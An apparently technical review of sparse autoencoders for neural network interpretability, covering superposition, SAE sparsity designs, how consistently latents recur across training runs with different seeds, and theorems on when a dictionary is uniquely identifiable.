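# Training Dynamics and Path Dependence in Sparse Dictionary Learning for Neural Network Interpretability

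## Sparse dictionaries and how they are trained

Sparse dictionary learning methods describe data as sums of a few elements from a large learned collection, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers apply them to activations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and output. They hope that each dictionary element will match one concept that a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of the first. Repeating the training from different random starting weights changes some of the elements. How much this matters depends on why it happens, which depends on what the training optimises.

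### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector, respond to a single thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes neurons hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When this neuron fires, an observer cannot tell from its activation which of the four caused it.

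The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a model to reconstruct five features of differing importance from a two-dimensional representation. When the features were active on most inputs, the model stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

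Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Sparser features interfere less because they are less often active at the same time. High-dimensional spaces also make it easier to fit in many directions with little overlap. In n dimensions, only n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

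All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. The strong version covers every concept, and the weak version covers only some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and counterexamples support this view. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of days of the week and months, which some language models represent as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. It also notes that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions are at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions do not overlap.

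Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks whose neurons were interpretable from the start, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron fires on only one feature and about 0.69 if it fires on two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

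The remaining option was to decompose activations after the network is trained. If there are more features than dimensions, the decomposition needs more directions than dimensions, which rules out standard tools such as principal component analysis. Finding more coefficients than there are activation values normally has no unique solution, but it becomes feasible when nearly all the coefficients are zero. Sparse dictionary learning addresses this case.

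In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding for natural images. They described each image as a sum of a few learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Two groups applied the approach to language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and write to, in models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each dictionary element and then predict from the description where the element would fire. Dictionary elements scored well above neurons and principal components on this test in early layers, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues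 decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on 8 billion activation vectors.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of non-negative numbers f, most of them zero:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = Df + c = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

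Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Each of the m units is a latent. Its row of E determines when it fires, and its column dᵢ of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary, and m is its width. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Papers often call latents "features", but it is better to reserve that word for directions in the network under study, because a given latent may or may not match one.

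Training minimises the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. The objective does not measure whether latents match human concepts, so any such match is a by-product of training.

The weights start random, and gradient descent adjusts them using small batches of shuffled activations. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps, using 8,192 activation vectors per step. A number called the seed fixes the starting weights and, in some studies, the order of the data.

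A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a two-dimensional activation and three latents whose decoder directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also analyse:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

In this example, the encoder rows are the same three vectors, the offsets are zero, and σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first true feature is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0), and its dot products with the three rows are 2, −1 and −1. Applying the ReLU gives f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. The dictionary can therefore represent three features in two dimensions, provided only one is present at a time.

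Adding the second feature at strength 1 gives x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only the first latent fires, the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.75. The second feature is lost because interference from the first cancels the second latent's input. Other encoder weights would only shift the error to other inputs. The three directions sum to zero, so an encoder row that gives 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂ has to give −1 on d₃, and the first latent's activation is then wrong for any input that contains both the first and third features.

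Classical dictionary methods search for the best non-negative coefficients on each input separately, and such a search would find 2 and 1. Bricken and colleagues preferred the cruder one-pass encoder, partly because it can handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a strong solver might recover features that the network could not use, since it has no such solver.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

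The natural sparsity penalty is the number of active latents. Almost any small change to the weights leaves this number unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The main SAE designs differ in how they work around this problem.

The early SAEs used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations. This penalty has a useful gradient, but it penalizes the size of the activations as well as the number of active latents. In the example with x = (2, 0) and λ = 0.4, the loss as a function of the first latent's activation is (2 − f₁)² + 0.4f₁, which has its minimum at f₁ = 1.8 rather than 2. The SAE therefore systematically underestimates activations, an effect known as shrinkage.

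Rescaling can also lower the L1 penalty without reducing the number of latents that fire. For example, doubling the length of d₁ and halving the first latent's encoder row reduces the activation from 2 to 1, which halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder direction at unit length. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. Unit length is also convenient because the decoder directions of two dictionaries can then differ only in where they point.

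The other three designs select latents more directly. Suppose that, before any selection, three latents of another SAE have values of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.2 on one input and 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 on a second.

| Method | Active on first input | Active on second input | What controls L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 3.0, 2.5, 1.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | λ, indirectly |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.5 | 1.0, 0.3 | k, for every input |
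| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.5, 1.2 | 1.0 | k, on average |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 1.2 | 1.0 | λ, through learned thresholds |

TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, although in practice it is trained with an extra loss term to revive dead latents, the ones that have stopped firing. Its weakness is that it allots as many latents to a nearly empty activation as to a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so the number of latents can vary between inputs. Their SAEs used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace this selection with a fixed threshold, so that the result for one input no longer depends on the others in the batch.

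JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 directly, so they have to deal with a missing gradient, since a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for any single input. The change does affect the loss averaged over many inputs, because some values lie right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that average effect from the values in a narrow window around the threshold. A threshold rises when the activations near it reduce reconstruction error by less than the penalty λ on each, and falls when they reduce it by more.

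These choices change which parts of the loss affect the weights. An L1 penalty pushes every active latent towards zero with constant strength. With JumpReLU's L0 penalty, the encoder and decoder weights are trained on reconstruction error alone, and the sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds. TopK also trains the weights only on reconstruction, and enforces sparsity in the selection step. Whether the objective favours a certain dictionary may therefore depend on the design.

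The newer designs are close in reconstruction quality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. BatchTopK also reconstructed better on Gemma 2 2B, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU as its main method for the Qwen3 models. None of these comparisons shows which design finds the right directions, and Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

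*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that transcoders and crosscoders share the SAE's structure. A transcoder takes the input of a network component, such as a feed-forward block, and predicts that component's output through sparse latents. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or models.

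### What can happen to a concept

A network might have features for animal, dog and collie. Every collie is a dog and every dog is an animal, so the three features often occur together. An SAE can divide them among its latents in several ways.

- **Splitting:** where a small dictionary has one latent for dogs, a larger one has a latent for collies and others for other kinds of dog.
- **Absorption:** a latent that seems to stand for dogs stays silent on collies, because the collie latent's decoder direction already contains the dog direction.
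- **Merging:** one latent's direction mixes animal and dog, which are correlated, and the name for this is hedging when the cause is that the dictionary has too few latents.
- **Path dependence:** two runs with the same data and objective end up with different latents for dogs because of their starting weights, the order of the data or some event during training.

Any of the first three could arise for different reasons. If the dictionary with the lowest loss is one in which the collie latent absorbs dog, then more careful training will only produce absorption more reliably, and fixing it requires a new objective. If a better dictionary exists but training did not reach it, different starting weights or a different schedule may help. Several dictionaries may also do equally well, in which case there is no basis in the data or the objective for calling one of them correct.

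### Why the order of the latents does not matter

Two runs can differ harmlessly in the order of their latents. In the worked example, exchanging the rows of latents 1 and 2 in E, their entries in b and their columns in D changes the reconstruction from f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ to f₂d₂ + f₁d₁ + f₃d₃, which is the same sum. The penalty is also the same, and so is the choice of active latents, as long as each latent keeps its own threshold. A dictionary of three latents therefore has six equivalent orderings. For the 4,096 latents of the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the number of orderings has more than 13,000 digits.

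The symmetry holds throughout training. If the latents in the starting weights are shuffled and the data stay the same, every later step is shuffled in the same way. A latent's number is therefore arbitrary, and latent 17 in one run has no particular connection to latent 17 in another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two dictionaries as equivalent when their directions agree after reordering and rescaling. Comparing two runs requires first pairing latents whose directions are close, and only the differences that remain after the best pairing are real.

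## How far two training runs differ

Researchers use several rules to pair up the latents of two runs. For the same two dictionaries, the share of latents that count as matching can vary by a factor of almost thirty depending on the rule.

### Measures of agreement

All the rules use cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1, which equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most studies treat two latents as the same if the cosine of their decoder directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. Directions in high-dimensional spaces rarely come this close by chance. In 512 dimensions, the absolute cosine of two random directions averages about 0.035. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the threshold by randomly rotating one of two trained dictionaries,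 which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner, usually by means of the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. The research group EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

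Once the latents are paired, one option is to average their cosines. Song and colleagues do this with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))|

Here m is the width, dᵢ and d′ⱼ are the decoder directions of the two runs, and π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The other option is to count the pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matches the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counts a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

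A small example shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose runs A and B each learn three latents, with these decoder directions:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), b₃ = (0, 0, 1)

| Cosine | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, and a₃ matches b₃. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so the agreement is 100%. One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once. The highest total cosine comes from pairing a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, which leaves a₂ with a cosine of 0.36. The share above the threshold falls to 67%, and PW-MCC is 0.77. If the encoder directions give the same pairing but those of a₃ and b₃ have a cosine of 0.6, only one of the three latents is shared under the strict rule.

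An average and a count can also rank pairs of runs in opposite orders. If two other runs had three matched cosines of 0.72, all their latents would pass the threshold, but their PW-MCC would be lower than A and B's.

Paulo and Belrose found that most latents get the same cosine under nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching, so the choice between them makes little difference in practice. The encoder requirement can matter far more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits. With a common training setup, 48% of latents had a decoder neighbour with a cosine above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% were shared under the strict rule.

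Some studies also report how often the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner, regardless of cosine similarity. This is a much weaker test. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. The two matchings agreed for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% met the strict rule. The matchings also agreed on one low-cosine pair of ReLU latents, in which one latent responded to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

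High cosines are better evidence that two latents do the same job. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each latent in a matched pair and then rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Lim and colleagues compared activations directly and found that the stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match in another run and at most 0.03 with their second-best match.

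All these measures compare runs two at a time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how often an individual latent reappears. For each latent in an anchor run, they count the other runs that contain a decoder direction matching the latent's at the 0.7 threshold. If latent i has a match in Xᵢ of N other runs, its estimated reappearance probability is Xᵢ/N. They call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, a stable latent has at least 91 matches and an unstable one has at most four.

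The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a typical pair of runs shared about three quarters of their latents under nearest-neighbour matching. But only 52% of latents were stable, while about 10% were unstable and the remaining 38% lay in between.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. After matching, the cosines formed a high cluster and a low one. By the strict rule, 42% of latents were shared. EleutherAI's earlier post on this setup reported 53%, and the paper does not explain the change. The post justifies the threshold of 0.7 on the grounds that it excludes more than 99% of the latents for which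 the encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

When Paulo and Belrose added seven more runs, they found that some latents recur reliably while many others hardly recur at all. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the eight other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, but the actual figure was about 35%. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

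Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only 30% of their latents. Both the model and the width differ from the Pythia experiment, so the effects of each cannot be separated using this result alone. In tests on Pythia-160M, however, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training.

Later work also found that fewer latents are stable at higher k. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK runs, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M for each value of k. The share of latents with a match in both other runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. Dead latents, which made up 69% of the dictionary at k = 256, caused part of the last drop, but only about 16% of the live latents were stable.

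The evidence on width is more mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at nine combinations of model and layer. The stable share was lower for the wider dictionary in seven cases and higher in two. On Pythia-160M, it rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 but fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7.

The share of stable latents found in one study is hard to generalize to another. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the layer that Lim and colleagues used. In Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary runs, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7. Their dictionaries were twice as wide as Lim and colleagues', but width is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because doubling it never changed the stable share by more than about 25 percentage points in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests. Some other part of the training setup probably matters,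 though neither study isolates it.

Most of these figures probably overstate how well fully independent runs would agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed and varied only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues warn that the shared order likely makes latents easier to match.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local optima, where no small change to the weights can improve it. Counting matches between runs cannot show whether those optima are equally good.

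### Higher scores with TopK

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M with three seeds, and SAEs of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B with two seeds. Each run used 500 million tokens. On Pythia, they tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The table gives the best scores for five of the seven types. The Gated SAE in the third row is trained with an L1 penalty, but it computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

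| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Part of the difference between a PW-MCC of about 0.80 and 42% of latents shared comes from the measures themselves. A latent with a matched cosine of 0.65 adds 0.65 to the sum that PW-MCC averages but does not count as shared. The measures do not explain the whole difference, because EleutherAI's mean cosine was also lower. In its post, the mean was 0.72 for latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the average over the whole dictionary was below Song and colleagues' 0.82. This comparison is rough, because EleutherAI averaged the encoder and decoder cosines, whereas PW-MCC uses only the decoder. Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries were also half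 as wide, were trained on a different part of the model, and had their sparsity chosen for consistency.

### Stability and reconstruction by SAE type

Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE types on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every dictionary. They also measured explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. The table includes HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

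| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
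| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the L1-trained SAE has a stable share 29 points higher than TopK's, but it reconstructs the activations less well. It is fairer to compare them at nearly equal explained variance, for which the L1-trained SAE needs 91 active latents and TopK needs 32. The L1-trained SAE's stable share is then 14 points higher, about half the earlier gap. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when reconstruction quality is matched. At an explained variance of 0.902, 60% of JumpReLU's latents are stable, compared with 50% of TopK's.

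TopK and BatchTopK show almost the same seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that this dependence comes mainly from the hard limit on active latents, and that applying the limit to each input or to a whole batch makes little difference.

### Why the studies disagree about L1

Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were the most consistent type between training runs and ReLU SAEs with L1 the least. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse, as did Paulo and Belrose, who reported that L1-trained ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity.

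Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of latents recurred between seeds, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). They note that those SAEs used ReLU and had fewer latents than their own. However, the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained may not have had fewer latents, since their dictionaries began with 46,080. About 26,000 of these were still alive in the ordinary L1-trained SAE they studied most closely.

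The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose report on Llama 3 8B almost certainly comes from TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues cite it as a result for "Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU with L1, which would fit their own ranking. Paulo and Belrose never label the SAEs explicitly, but the only comparison of activation functions they describe is on GPT-2, and EleutherAI's earlier post, which already included SAEs with 131,000 latents, describes the work as limited to TopK. The 30% figure is therefore evidence that wide TopK dictionaries are unstable, and is not evidence against L1.

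One study uses a mean and the other a threshold, but this difference is unlikely to explain the reversal. If we plot the share of latents that are matched at each threshold, the area under the curve equals the mean cosine. An SAE type with more matches at every threshold must therefore also have the higher mean. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that the L1-trained SAE was always the most stable. This is strong evidence but not proof, because their curves show the shares of stable and unstable latents rather than matches between pairs of runs.

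Tuning for consistency could matter more. Song and colleagues tuned every type, but the range of settings they tried may have favoured TopK. On Pythia, the best L1 penalty was the strongest one they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. When Ghosh and colleagues used the same range of penalties for ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the weakest left about 1,290 latents active on an average input, whereas Song and colleagues' best TopK SAEs used 20 on Pythia and 80 on Gemma. Gerasimov and colleagues found that both L1 and TopK SAEs were less stable with more active latents, so a denser L1-trained SAE would be at a disadvantage.

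Dead and rarely active latents are the best-supported explanation for the gap. Song and colleagues report that the distribution of similarity scores for their L1-trained SAE on Pythia peaks at zero, which they attribute to dead latents. A dead latent gets no ordinary training signal, so nothing moves it towards the same direction in two runs, but it is still included in PW-MCC. If dead latents had matched cosines of about 0.1, roughly half of the L1 dictionary would have to be dead for its live latents to average the same as TopK's. That is a large share, so dead latents may explain only part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. Only 0.3% of latents in their sparser L1 dictionary were unstable, so very few could have been dead.

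Song and colleagues' results also suggest that the L1 penalty is not the problem. The Gated SAE uses one too, and it scored 0.74 on Pythia with few dead latents.

Unequal reconstruction cannot fully explain the reversal. It inflates L1's advantage in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at equal sparsity, but a smaller advantage remains when reconstruction is equal.

The choice of model remains a possible cause. Both direct comparisons that favour L1 used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, so the ranking of SAE types can change with the model or the training setup. Ghosh and colleagues also found an L1 advantage on Gemma. When they compared SAEs trained on 50 million activations with their 500-million references, 47% of ReLU latents were shared under the strict rule, against 29% for BatchTopK. But those runs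 used different amounts of data. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same index in both runs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights.

L1-trained SAEs are probably more stable than TopK SAEs when few of their latents die, at least on GPT-2. Song and colleagues' low score for L1 probably reflects their training setup more than the penalty itself. One could test this directly by training both types on the same model at matched reconstruction and computing PW-MCC over live latents only.

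## Why one objective allows many dictionaries

Two runs with the same data and objective may still differ after the best pairing of their latents, for the same three possible reasons that explain splitting, absorption and merging. The outcome may score better on the objective than the alternatives, training may have got stuck before reaching a better dictionary, or several dictionaries may score equally well, in which case the starting weights or the data order determine which one a run reaches.

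Comparing the losses of two runs only partly shows whether either got stuck above the lowest possible loss. If the losses differ, the run with the higher loss got stuck. If they are equal, both runs may have reached the lowest possible loss, or both may have got stuck at the same higher value. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the lowest loss that any dictionary can reach, which we can calculate for small examples but nobody knows for a real SAE.

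### When only one dictionary fits

Some sparse data fix the dictionary that produced them. The first requirement is that no activation has two equally sparse descriptions. A dictionary D satisfies the spark condition at sparsity k if, for any two lists of coefficients f and f′ with at most k non-zero entries each,

Df = Df′ implies f = f′.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a test for whether two different k-sparse lists can produce the same vector from a dictionary. The test uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, two different k-sparse lists can't produce the same vector, because their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and would make 2k or fewer directions linearly dependent.

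In the first worked example, the three directions 120° apart sum to zero and any two of them are independent, so their spark is 3. The spark condition therefore holds at k = 1 and fails at k = 2. Since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) describe the same activation. An SAE could not use the second code, because its feature activations are never negative. Failing the spark condition therefore suggests that an SAE's codes may be ambiguous, but does not prove that they are.

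Higher dimensions make the condition much easier to meet. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations, directions in general position have a spark of 769, which is enough for any k up to 384. But trained dictionaries may not be in general position. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that found many pairs of nearly opposite directions in trained dictionaries. An exactly opposite pair would reduce the spark to 2 and break the condition even at k = 1.

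Song and colleagues build their case for consistent SAEs on a theorem from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k latents from m. The theorem states that there is a set of k × C(m, k)² k-sparse lists with the following property. If D satisfies the spark condition, and a second dictionary D′ reproduces all the resulting activations exactly with k-sparse lists of its own, then

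D′ = DPΛ,

where P reorders the directions and Λ rescales them. The original theorem requires the spark condition only of the dictionary that generated the data, whereas the version that Song and colleagues state requires it of both.

Real SAEs miss most of what the theorem needs.

| Requirement | Real SAEs |
|---|---|
| At most k active latents on every input | TopK guarantees this, but the other designs control only an average or a penalty |
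| Zero reconstruction error | A TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left a squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1 |
| Enough varied data | With 16,384 latents and k = 20, the theorem's set has about 10¹³³ members, and Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens |
| The spark condition | Unknown, because there are too many combinations of latents to check |

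The data requirement is less restrictive in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 true features and k = 3, the theorem's set would have 940,800 members, but Song and colleagues used only 50,000 activations and their TopK SAEs still came close to the true dictionary. The 2011 paper concludes that a large enough random sample typically gives a unique answer.

The reconstruction error matters more, and Nelson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that allows some error. They require the latents that are active on any two inputs to be close enough to perpendicular, as a group, that D roughly preserves the length of any list built from them. They also require every latent to appear in two lists that have no other latent in common. Under these and some milder conditions, the differences between two runs' dictionaries and activations shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem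 does not give the size of these differences at an error of 0.166.

The second requirement fails for hierarchies. If a collie latent always fires with a dog latent, any two inputs that activate the collie latent also activate the dog latent. The theorem therefore does not apply to a dictionary that fully represents both levels.

Even when two dictionaries agree, they can activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that selects different latents on some inputs. In their TopK runs on Pythia-160M, matched decoder directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but on the same input, only 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. With k = 40, that is roughly 23 shared latents out of the 40 active in each run.

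### What a one-layer encoder cannot compute

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training leads to the spark condition through what they call the round-trip property, meaning that decoding a k-sparse list f and encoding the result returns f. If this held for every k-sparse list, the spark condition would follow, because whenever two such lists satisfied Df = Df′, encoding both sides would give f = f′.

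A one-layer encoder cannot have this property for every list if k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for ReLU encoders, and a small change to their argument extends it to TopK:

1. Let G = ED. The entry Gᵢⱼ is the response of latent i's encoder row to latent j's decoder direction.
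2. Suppose latents i and j are both active. The encoder has to return the right value for i whatever the strength of j, so Gᵢⱼ must be 0. It also has to return i at its own strength, so Gᵢᵢ must be 1.
3. This applies to every pair of latents, so G must be the identity matrix, whose rank is the number of latents.
4. The rank of G cannot exceed the dimension of the activations, because E acts on vectors of that dimension. With more latents than dimensions, this is a contradiction.

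The amortisation gap is the shortfall between the encoder's output and the best sparse description of the same input. "Amortised" refers to training one encoder for all inputs instead of solving a separate problem for each. The lost second feature in the first worked example is an instance of this gap.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that the encoder must fail on some k-sparse lists, but not that those lists are common. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder recovers most random lists if its weights start close to the true dictionary.

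But it does undercut the argument for TopK. A dictionary can satisfy the spark condition without an encoder that inverts it, but then the round-trip property cannot be the reason it satisfies the condition. Together, the two theorems also rule out zero error if the data contained every k-sparse combination of features. By the uniqueness theorem, an SAE with zero error would have to return every list correctly up to order and scale, which no one-layer encoder can do.

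The gap can also change which dictionary has the lowest loss. An SAE's loss depends on the activations its own encoder produces, so a dictionary that suits a one-layer encoder can have a lower loss than the dictionary that would be best with ideal activations.

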